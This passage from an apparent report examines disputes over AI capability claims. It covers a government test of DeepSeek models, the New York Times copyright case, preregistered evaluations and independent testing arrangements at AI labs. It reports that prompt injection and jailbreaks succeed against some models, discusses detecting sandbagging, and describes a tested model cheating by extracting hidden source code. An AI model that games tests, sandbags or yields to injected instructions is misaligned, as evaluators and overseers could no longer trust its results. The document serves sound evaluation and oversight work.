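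In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

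The US government was open about its interest in the result. The Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry, was evaluating that industry's main foreign competitor. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) quotes the Secretary of Commerce calling reliance on DeepSeek's models "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation also served the government's AI Action Plan, which aims to assess foreign models and secure American leadership (Digital Watch, *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*).

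CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models won on nearly all of them, with the largest gaps in software engineering and computer security. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that malicious instructions hidden in the material given to an agent were 12 times as likely to take over a DeepSeek model as an American one. It also reports that when testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of harmful requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

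This design is open to several objections. The 94% and 8% figures measure safeguards, not capability, yet the summary lists them beside performance as another way in which DeepSeek lags. The cost claim rests on one American model that was 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best at a similar level of performance. Finding one such model among four is easier than showing that American models are cheaper in general. The announcement also describes DeepSeek as behind in adoption while crediting its products with driving a rapid rise in the use of Chinese models. Both claims are true, since the first is about the level of adoption and the second is about its growth.

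Testers with confidential questions may not want to send them to a Chinese developer's servers, so they have to find another host for its open model. Epoch AI found that hosts served a newly released open model noticeably worse than an established one, which would make early tests underestimate such models. When Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on FrontierMath, it used an American host for data security. It encountered so many errors that it tested only a random sample of 100 problems and reported a larger margin of error. On public benchmarks, the model had performed equally well on that host and on DeepSeek's servers.

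CAISI's later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 included PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI built and kept private. This answers the common objection that public benchmarks are a poor guide because any developer can train for them. These are NIST's figures for seven of the nine benchmarks, with each model at a high reasoning setting.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
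|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (security) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |

From this table, an admirer of DeepSeek could quote the mathematics results, where V4 equals or nearly equals GPT-5.5, while an American official could quote PortBench, where V4 is 34 points behind. The gap is only 7 points on SWE-bench Verified, a public test of the same general skill as PortBench. This difference could mean that DeepSeek tuned its model to the public tests, but does not prove it.

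The scores for GPT-5.4 mini are evidence against that. OpenAI's small model scored almost the same as DeepSeek V4 on both SWE-bench Verified and PortBench. Claude Opus 4.6 also trails GPT-5.5 by 2 points on the public test and by 18 on the private one. PortBench seems simply to separate strong models from weaker ones better, while all the models score close to the maximum on the mathematics tests. So the table supports the claim that DeepSeek V4 was well behind the best American model on hard software and security work. It gives no particular reason to think that DeepSeek had gamed any of the tests, or at least not more than its American competitors had.

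CAISI keeps PortBench's tasks private, so nobody can train on them. The remaining weakness is that this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tasks or the scaffold happen to suit American models. The July 2026 finding on Kimi K3 was joint with UK AISI, so it at least had a second government's testers behind it, though that government is a US ally.

### The New York Times and ChatGPT

In December 2023 The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement, accusing them of building a substitute for the newspaper. Its complaint showed their chatbots reproducing passages of its articles almost word for word, and an exhibit listed 100 examples from GPT-4. Because the Times was seeking damages, it had a reason to present copying as the model's routine behavior, while OpenAI had a reason to present it as accidental.

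OpenAI first responded in a public statement in January 2024, calling ChatGPT's reproduction of Times articles a "rare bug" (Fortune, 2024). It said the Times might have manipulated its prompts and "cherry-picked their examples from many attempts", which is an accusation of selective demonstration. Its motion to dismiss in February was harsher. The opening, reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024), alleged that the Times "paid someone to hack OpenAI’s products" and needed tens of thousands of attempts to get its "highly anomalous results". The filing also claimed that nobody can use ChatGPT "to serve up Times articles at will" in ordinary use (Carrier Management, 2024).

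The Times replied in March that it had prompted the model with the first few words or sentences of its articles, and that the model had supplied more of the text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts*, 2024). On this account, the model was continuing text it had memorised, and no hacking took place. OpenAI's filing, as quoted by Legal Dive, describes much the same mechanism, saying that a model trained many times on the same passage is more likely to complete it verbatim when prompted to.

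The two sides agreed that GPT-4 could reproduce articles under some prompts, but disagreed about how unusual those prompts were. The number of attempts does little to settle this. Suppose it took 30,000 attempts to produce 100 examples, an average of 300 attempts each. Every prompt may have had the same small chance of working, in which case an ordinary user who typed in the start of an article would almost never see the rest. Or most of the attempts may have gone into finding out which articles the model had memorised, and for those articles the same prompt worked nearly every time. A success rate for each prompt would show which explanation is right, but the passages of the filings reported in the press do not include one.

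How much the frequency matters depends on what the Times is trying to prove. One long verbatim passage that the user did not supply is good evidence that the model has retained that article, however many attempts it took. To prove that ChatGPT replaces a subscription, the Times would need to show that readers can get articles this way without much trouble. OpenAI's lawyer Joseph Gratz kept to the second claim at a hearing in January 2025. OPB's *'The New York Times' takes OpenAI to court* (2025) reports that he told the court that regurgitating whole articles is not what ChatGPT is designed to do "and not what it does", and repeated the point about the number of queries.

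Retesting the current product would settle little. OpenAI had promised to fix the bug, so a failure to reproduce the passages today would be expected whether the old behaviour was common or rare. Records of real use are better evidence. The court let the main copyright claims go forward in 2025, and in January 2026 the judge upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Those rulings did not decide whether the examples in the complaint were typical, but a sample that large could show how often ordinary users received passages of Times articles during the period it covers.

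### Tasks, effort and the meaning of "can"

The two sides in the Mythos dispute were mainly describing different tasks. The small models recognised a flaw in an extract, which did not contradict Anthropic's claim about finding it in an operating system. The choice of task also matters in the argument over Chinese models, since a reader's impression of DeepSeek V4 depends on whether the test is school-competition mathematics or unfamiliar software work. Lawsen's retest of the Tower of Hanoi changed the task too, by asking for a program instead of a list of moves.

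Differences in computing, and probably in scaffolding, were central to the o3 case, but the model had also changed between the two tests while keeping its name. Differences in effort played a smaller part in the Mythos case, where nobody knows what Semgrep's models would have found with a much larger budget.

The New York Times and OpenAI disagreed about what "can" means. The newspaper had shown that the model did something, and the company answered that customers do not ordinarily see it. The dispute over Apple's paper was partly of the same kind. The paper's strongest evidence concerned reliable execution without tools, whereas Lawsen defended the models' knowledge of the method, and a model may well know a method without executing it reliably. More runs would have narrowed the disagreement about o3, and a count of false alarms would have narrowed the one about Mythos. In the New York Times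 and Apple disputes, the parties would first have had to agree on what they were counting.

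## Evaluation protocols fixed before testing

In most of those disputes, each side chose its own tasks and settings, and the two sides argued about the choices only after seeing the scores. In preregistration, before any results exist, researchers write down their hypothesis, test and analysis and deposit this plan with a registry that records the date. Most countries require this for clinical trials, as Carro, Burnell and colleagues note in *PREP-Eval*, a proposed protocol for planning and registering AI evaluations.

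Fixing an evaluation protocol before testing mainly guards against p-hacking, trying one analysis after another until one gives a statistically significant result. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) gives the example of Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell University. Journals retracted 18 of the laboratory's papers after investigators found that its researchers had often sliced and reanalysed their data until something significant appeared.

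Tests of predictive software leave similar room for choice. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicts how often people will share a social media post. The model is right almost 100% of the time about whether a post will get at least ten shares, mainly because few posts do. The same approach explains about 35% of the variation in how many shares each post gets. Researchers who named their measure in advance could still switch to the more flattering one afterwards, but readers would see the change.

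### Tuning before registering

Preregistration protects a drug trial because the patients' results don't exist when the researchers file the plan. But a party can test a released language model before filing anything. It can try 200 prompts on Monday, register the best one on Tuesday and run the registered test on Wednesday. The registration date would be genuine and the result would probably replicate, but readers wouldn't know about the other 199 prompts.

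Reviewing the plan helps a little. Carro and colleagues point out that if a reviewer or auditor demands even small changes, a party that has secretly finished its study can't simply file that study as a plan. But the party can make the changes and search again, since a new search takes little effort.

### Registering for the next model

Thomas and colleagues propose to restore the missing protection by testing on a model that nobody can query yet. The procedure runs as follows.

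1. The researchers develop their prompts, settings and analysis on current models, with as much trial and error as they like.
2. They register the whole procedure, including how to read the answers, what to do with invalid ones and which future models are eligible. The eligibility rule must be precise enough for a stranger to apply to any new release.
3. They wait for the first eligible model.
4. They run the registered procedure on that model and report the result.

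To test this, Thomas and colleagues chose two tasks whose answers they knew. In the first, a model labelled 100 peer reviews as written by a person or by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so presumably none were written by AI. In the second, a model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day had fewer in about half the pairs, so any claim that diet advice had worked overnight would be false.

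The researchers ran 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI with 11 configurations. Some configurations nudged the model towards the false conclusion, for example by describing the second day as a follow-up at which healthier food was likely. Others changed only the temperature or put ten items in one prompt. A combination of model and configuration counted as a successful manipulation if it labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI or put the second day lower in at least 53% of pairs.

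| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Successful manipulations | 23 | 44 |
| Failed on the next model | 17 (73.9%) | 32 (72.7%) |
| Still worked on the next model | 26% | 27% |
| Share of all valid combinations that crossed the line | 12% | 24% |

The last row, which comes from counting entries in the paper's published results, helps to explain the others. On the food diaries, a configuration that misled one model was hardly more likely than a random one to mislead the next, so tuning in private had lost almost all its value. It kept some of its value on the reviews, where a tuned configuration was about twice as likely as a random one to mislead the next model. The protocol does not prevent the mistakes that models make without any tuning, so about a quarter of the false results persisted.

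Most of the manipulations were also small. With 100 pairs of diaries, a result needs to reach 59% to be statistically significant, and only two of the 44 did. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about manipulations strong enough to be published in a journal as discoveries.

Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the experiment on 25 March 2026, and xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Of the seven configurations that had manipulated the previous model, GPT-5.4, six failed on Grok 4.20, and the exception was a high-temperature run on the food diaries. Seven cases from one pair of models is a small sample, and even if the cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from roughly 49% to 97%. The registered list of pilot models also did not include GPT-5.4, which had just come out.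 This omission does not seem to have inflated the failure rate, since all five configurations that manipulated the model before it, GPT-5.3, also failed on Grok 4.20.

The protocol blocked at least 60% of attempts even when a cunning researcher registered whichever configuration had the strongest effect on the latest model, or had worked on the most models so far. It blocked at least half when the researcher restricted the eligible models to one company, though some companies had few cases. When Thomas and colleagues altered the diary data to contain a real effect, the next model detected it about as often as a second run of the same model did. The median wait for a new model would have been ten days for someone who registered on a random day during the study.

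Waiting for new models without registering a plan would not have prevented false results, because four of the six models released after the registration still had at least one configuration that produced one, and a researcher free to search would have found it. The more serious loophole is to register many plans privately and publish only the one that succeeds. If each plan independently had a 27% chance of succeeding, ten plans would give a 96% chance of at least one success. Registries have partial defences. AsPredicted blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework makes every plan public after a set period.

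### Claims about one named model

The next-model protocol suits research that uses the model as a measuring instrument. Someone who wants to know how many peer reviews AI wrote does not care which model does the labelling, so a newer one is as good or better. The protocol can also test a claim about a class of models. Apple's researchers could have registered their puzzles along with a prediction that the next reasoning model would fail once the puzzles reached a certain size.

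A protocol fixed in advance for future models can't settle a dispute about one named model. If OpenAI says that o3 solves a quarter of FrontierMath and Epoch AI measures a tenth, nobody can tell who was right from the score of o3's successor. Outside testers who have not yet had access to a new model are a partial exception. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends that testers agree on their experiments, and even on a draft report, before they start working with the model. This limits the testers' freedom but not the developer's, because the developer has been able to query the model for months.

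When the model already exists, something else must be new, most obviously the tasks. Held-out tasks work only if the testers use them once. Hofman and colleagues describe a researcher who sees a disappointing final score, adjusts the model and runs the final test again. The second score is biased because the researcher has now tuned the model to those tasks. They recommend registering twice, first before any training, to fix the question and the measure, and again just before the final test.

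NAAIMES suggests dividing a benchmark into three parts: two to five tasks for observing the model's behavior, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score. A quarter of a 200-question benchmark is only 50 questions, which gives the final score a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. Settling a dispute over a 5-point difference would require a much larger final set. NAAIMES treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and notes that a smaller share is enough for tuning when the benchmark is very large.

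### Checklists, logs and many prompts

UK AISI's checklist for elicitation experiments deals mainly with under-elicitation. Its steps include setting a baseline, deciding on the type of analysis, running a pilot study and keeping test data out of the tuning. They also include fixing gross failures, checking that the model uses its tools properly and trying all the prompting techniques that might help. UK AISI asks its researchers to report failed experiments as well as successful ones, partly so that colleagues do not repeat them. Following the checklist makes an honest tester less likely to give up too early, but a dishonest tester could follow most of it and still choose which results to publish.

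Reporting scores over many prompts makes it harder to choose a prompt for the result it gives, because readers see the range of scores as well as the best one. But Thomas and colleagues warn that a party can also choose which variations to include. Twenty prompts that all suit a model look like a thorough test. One solution is to register the random seed, the number of prompts to draw, and the program that generates them, such as the one Sclar and colleagues wrote for prompt formats.

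Comparisons between models also need equal tuning budgets, which a plan can fix in trials, hours and dollars. Hofman and colleagues note that researchers, like companies, may put more work into their own method than into the baselines it has to beat.

Logs show how many attempts were made, which selective demonstrations leave out. NAAIMES tells testers to record every setting they tried or discarded, keep the full inputs and outputs, and label each run as debugging, development or final test. However, a party that keeps its own log can delete entries. A log on someone else's server is harder to edit, and the model provider's usage records can show whether runs are missing, as long as the provider is not a party to the dispute.

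VERSIO-AI, the reporting checklist attached to Gringras and Salahshoor's audit, requires less. It has 13 items, three of which form a minimum for nearly every paper: the exact model version, the level of capability the paper makes claims about, and whether reasoning mode was on. They estimate that reporting these three takes about two sentences, and propose that journals reject papers without them before review. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues have published another checklist, *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. Such lists take little effort to complete and would fix many of the omissions in the audit, but they rely on authors to describe their own work, so a paper could state all three facts correctly and still leave out 40 failed prompts. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in 2028, but say that linking any improvement to the checklist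 would take a separate study.

### What Starace's plan made visible

Starace's comparison of scaffolds is a good example of how a registered plan helps readers, because Starace lists the departures from it. Starace switched reasoning off and gave the three scaffolds different tools, although the plan had promised them the same set. Starace also renamed a scaffold first called "triframe-style" because its design was too different from METR's. Some reruns, unlike the original runs, cut the oldest material from long inputs. Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished, which left half of the 30 combinations of model, scaffold and difficulty level incomplete.

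Without the plan, a reader could have found most of these facts in a careful methods section, but would not have known which were intended. The unequal tools might have looked like a deliberate feature of the designs. Starace also planned to submit results on GAIA's held-out questions, whose answers are not public, but never did. That test would have helped to show whether the models had seen the public answers in training. Papers rarely mention tests that their authors considered and dropped, so without the plan readers would not have known about this one.

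The audit by Gringras and Salahshoor contains a similar disclosure. Their plan required them to stop if three AI models agreed on a paper's main model less than 80% of the time in a sample of papers. The models agreed 79.2% of the time, and the auditors continued. The shortfall is trivial, and readers can judge that for themselves because the threshold was on record.

### Opponents who design the test together

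A plan written by one party alone still reflects that party's idea of a fair test. In an adversarial collaboration, a format that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted, researchers who disagree design or analyse a study together, usually with a neutral colleague as arbiter.

A well-known case concerned money and happiness. In 2010, Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton reported that day-to-day happiness stopped rising with income at about $75,000 a year. In 2021, Matthew Killingsworth reported that it kept rising. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published the result in 2023. They found that happiness levelled off at around $100,000 for roughly the least happy fifth of people and kept rising for everyone else.

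They also worked out why the first study had gone wrong. Its yes-or-no questions could not distinguish happy people from very happy ones, so in effect it measured unhappiness. Benchmarks have the same fault when every model scores close to the maximum. Neither side would probably have found this alone, since each had data that supported its own conclusion. But both men were academics and had little to lose by being partly wrong. A company in a lawsuit, or one about to launch a product, risks much more by agreeing to a joint test.

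### A protocol for two parties and one model

Suppose a developer says that its model can repair faults in software it has never seen, and a critic disagrees. They could use the following procedure to settle as much of the dispute as possible. The numbers are illustrative.

1. They agree on the claim in writing: a dated version of the model repairs at least 60% of faults of a certain kind, in one attempt each, at a cost of no more than $5 per fault. They also agree on what counts as a repair and whether the model is told which file to look in. The argument over Mythos and the small models would have been much shorter if the parties had done this.
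2. They commission 400 new tasks and split them at random. Both sides see the first 200. A third party keeps the rest.
3. Each side has $10,000 of model use and 80 hours of work to tune a configuration on the open half, and logs every run. The developer may build any scaffold it likes. The critic uses only what an ordinary customer could switch on.
4. Each side hands over one finished configuration. To stop the critic from winning with a deliberately bad one, neither configuration may score below the model's default settings on the open half.
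5. The third party runs both configurations once on the sealed half, in the same week, and publishes all the results.

Before the test, the parties sign a table stating what each range of scores would mean. The standard error of a score near 60% on 200 tasks is about 3.5 points, so they agree that 67% or more confirms the claim, 53% or less refutes it for that configuration, and anything between leaves it open.

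| Developer's configuration | Critic's configuration | Agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 67% or more | 67% or more | The model can do it, and customers can expect it to |
| 67% or more | 53% or less | The model can do it with an expert set-up, but not in ordinary use |
| 53% or less | 67% or more | The model can do it, and the developer's tuning did not carry over to new tasks |
| 53% or less | 53% or less | Neither side reached 60% with this budget, and the developer withdraws the claim |

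The second row is probably the most useful, because each party would have been right about a different claim and both would have to acknowledge it. The last row shows only that two motivated teams failed to elicit the ability within a stated budget. That is a good reason to stop advertising the ability, but a weaker reason to call the model safe.

The sealed half also limits the benefit of luck. A developer might try 300 configurations on the open tasks and find one that scores 75%, but only one can be run on the sealed tasks, where its score will drop by however much of the 75% was luck. If both configurations had a true score of 60%, the chance that at least one would reach 67% is at most about 5%. The test is not very sensitive, however. A configuration with a true score of 70% would pass about 84% of the time, and one with a true score of 65% only about 30% of the time, so parties who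 expect a close result need more tasks.

### Elicitation as a craft

The main objection to fixing a protocol in advance is that nobody can specify good elicitation beforehand. UK AISI calls it "part science, part craft". For example, an experienced engineer might read a few failed runs, notice that the model keeps working in the wrong folder, and add a line to the prompt. A plan that fixed every prompt in advance would forbid this change, and would probably produce a low score that reflected the plan's restrictions more than the model's ability.

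The illustrative protocol avoids the problem by leaving the search free while fixing its budget, its end date and the test that follows. A plan can also specify when to stop looking for improvements. Under METR's (2024) guidelines, testers work on a set of practice tasks and sort the failures into types. They must fix every failure unrelated to ability, such as a refusal or a program that cuts off the instructions. For the rest, they may stop once they have dealt with every major type, or with the five most important if new ones keep appearing. An outsider then reads the transcripts of the final test and checks that each remaining failure has an explanation that fits the rules.

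METR lets testers repair failures unrelated to the model's ability, such as crashes, even during the final test. This gives testers back some discretion, and METR warns that if exclusions and reruns lower the score significantly, somebody may be gaming the test. In a two-sided dispute, either party might also use repairs to raise its own score, so the third party should decide which repairs to allow without knowing whose configuration crashed. METR described its guidelines as informed guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them.

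A plan fixed in advance only partly answers the objection. Eighty hours of work from a gifted engineer are worth more than eighty from an average one, and no plan can equalise talent. The losing side can also say that its best idea came a week too late. It can then register that idea and test it on fresh tasks, which is more useful than arguing about the old ones.

### The debate in language research

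Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) have debated whether to make preregistration routine. Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) argued for it in *Preregistering NLP research*. They especially favour registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and commits to publishing the study whatever the results. Null results then have the same chance of publication as positive ones, and reviewers can catch mistakes before the experiment begins. Van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge that plans have gaps, that preregistration doesn't suit some kinds of research, and that a dishonest researcher can register a study that is already finished.

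*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) is a reply, published two years later, written as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. Its sceptic makes several points that bear on capability disputes. Most papers reuse existing datasets, so researchers can look at the data before they register. Making a prediction public may make people more determined to prove themselves right. Negative results are also harder to establish than positive ones, for the same reason that it is harder to prove a model cannot do something than to prove it can, and preregistration does not change this.

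The other philosopher replies that relying on old datasets is a fault anyway, and that plans may change as long as authors disclose the changes. Neither side has much evidence. Søgaard and colleagues found only one study of whether preregistration increases trust in science, and it was too small to give a clear answer. The worry about stubbornness is plausible, but a company that has advertised its model's abilities is already publicly committed, with or without a registered plan.

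As a compromise, Søgaard and colleagues would require preregistration only for studies that test a definite claim in a field where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine or law. They would also let authors relabel a study as exploratory if the plan cannot be followed. By that standard, a developer should have a registered plan for any test it cites to show that its model is safe to release. An engineer trying out prompts on a new model would not need one, as long as anyone who publishes the results labels them exploratory.

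## Testing by neutral third parties

The protocol for two opposing parties needed a third party to keep the sealed tasks and run the final test. Using a neutral tester directly addresses selective demonstration and motivated elicitation, because a tester that gains nothing from a high or low score has no reason to put more effort into tuning one model than another or to leave some runs unreported. It does much less to prevent under-elicitation, because a neutral tester may still lack time, money, skill or access, any of which tends to lower the score.

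In April 2025, METR had little time to test OpenAI's o3 before its release. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR expected that more elicitation effort would have produced higher scores. As a rough illustration of how large this effect could be, suppose that the true scores of different set-ups have a standard deviation of 4 points and that anyone can measure them accurately. The best of three set-ups then averages 3.4 points above the mean, and the best of thirty averages 8.2. A tester with time for three would report a score about 5 points below that of a developer who tried thirty, even though neither favoured a particular result. A developer that wants a low official score can therefore hand over the model a week before launch, without needing to influence the tester's judgement.

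### What a tester needs access to

| Access | Error that follows from its absence |
|---|---|
| The public model | Nobody outside can check the developer's claims, so an inflated score may stand |
| A version without safety refusals | Refusals count as failures, so the score is too low |
| Fine-tuning | Abilities that prompts don't bring out stay hidden, so the score is too low |
| Internal models | The results describe an older model, so the public underrates the company's best one |
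| Raw reasoning and logs | Cheating passes for success and deliberate failure for inability, so the score can be too high or too low |

Testers need the least help from developers when a model's parameters are public, because anyone with the hardware can prompt and fine-tune the model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists its assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models as having no company involvement. With a closed model, the developer decides what access a tester gets beyond the public product, and the product may include limits the tester cannot see, as Claude Fable 5 did at its release.

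For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the model's raw reasoning, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex scaffold, and a "railfree" version, evidently one without the usual guardrails. If a model refuses 30 of 100 hacking tasks but could have solved half of those, a tester without such a version will understate its score by 15 points. Fine-tuning can help detect sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. In Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, training on one correct demonstration exposed both sandbaggers after more than sixteen prompts had failed to do so.

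The main issue with access to internal models is when outside testers get it. In its account of its external testing, OpenAI says it has supported outside evaluations of early versions since GPT-4. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version, shortly before release. Some of the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using a model internally. Public test results for a released model also don't show what its unreleased successor can do.

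The GPT-5.6 Sol test also shows why a tester needs detailed records of what a model did. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with ReAct. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR usually counts detected cheating as failure, which gave the model a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40). Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and discarding the runs with detected cheating gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400). A tester who saw only which submissions had passed would have reported the largest figure. METR published all three figures but considered none of them robust. Even a neutral tester with good access may therefore end up without a usable number.

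### The arrangements in late 2026

| Tester | Who pays | Who picks the tests | What the company controls | Published by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | METR takes no fee; Anthropic supplies computing and workspace | METR | Redactions, but no veto | An assessment of research speed and reviews of a risk report |
| Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce at OpenAI | METR and Transluce take no fee; OpenAI supplies computing | The assessors, within a scope agreed with OpenAI | Scope, redactions and requests for delay | Mainly plans and terms |
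| UK AISI and CAISI | Taxpayers | The institutes | Access beyond the public model | Tests of Chinese and American models |
| European Commission | Taxpayers | The Commission | Little, since refusing access risks a fine | Formal investigations still at the planning stage |

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive it. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with its internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company cannot veto their conclusions, but it can demand that they leave out certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

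METR had worked under tighter terms before. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But they had worked only from the company's internal report, so they could check its reasoning better than its facts.

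Two publications followed on 5 November. For the larger one, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks and training compute, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. When they included models from all developers, one of their measures of acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier rate. They considered that Anthropic might have under-elicited its old models, which would make its earlier figures too low and its recent progress look faster than it was.

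METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagrees with Anthropic about an early warning threshold, considering it plausible that the models had already crossed it. A developer facing costly safeguards has reason to prefer the opposite conclusion, so METR's terms evidently allowed unwelcome findings.

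Anthropic's other evaluators work under different terms. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Readers of any report from inside Anthropic should therefore check which terms applied to it.

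OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the resulting pilot much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the four assessors on 16 November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. Starting in early December, they have six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and a selection of OpenAI's alignment tests. They may ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

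Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and will set its own priorities within it. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) compares this work to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the pilot falls well short of Altman's promise. Most of these assessments also concern how models tend to behave, so they will bear only indirectly on disputes over capabilities.

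### Trade secrets and the right to publish

If a company can cut a neutral evaluator's report, it can still select which results the public sees. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the negotiations who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Weeks earlier, Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies insisted on strict control until at least 5 October. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October, a week before it announced METR's terms.

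Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their own methods, findings and publications, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators until they know its models. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports, usually removed only secret details, and let evaluators say when it had made large cuts.

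The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices could take secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. If that bar had applied to whole organisations, it would have been harder to compare two companies' internal models by the same methods. METR has since agreed to work at both companies, so the arrangements evidently don't include such a bar.

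A company's fear of exposing its secrets is reasonable, but those secrets are often the evidence that testers need. Anthropic lists information about computing and training as commercially sensitive, and METR needed data on training compute to judge how fast the company was progressing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

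It is better for readers to know that something was left out, though they can't infer much from the omission. In the models of Grossman and Milgrom, an audience that notices missing information assumes the worst. Here the company could say it withheld a table to keep it from rivals, so readers can't tell whether the table would have embarrassed the company or helped a rival. They can give some weight to the word of a tester who saw the table and has no stake in the answer, but nobody outside can check it.

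OpenAI's agreements with outside testers are meant to keep the testers' word credible. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may not ask Apollo Research for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models, so the public may hear nothing about models that only an embedded tester can see. Transluce's unredacted findings will, however, go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

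Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI, in its principles for assessors, also asks for time to fix problems before publication. This is sensible for a security flaw, but in a capability dispute a delay may mean that readers learn about a model only after a better one has replaced it.

Some earlier tests gave the developer even more power. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR asked readers not to treat the test as formal oversight.

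### Governments as testers

Government institutes choose their own tests and don't rely on developers for income, but they need developers to provide some of the access. For instance, they can test a closed model without its safeguards only if the developer switches them off. Governments may also have a stake in the results, as in the American tests of Chinese models.

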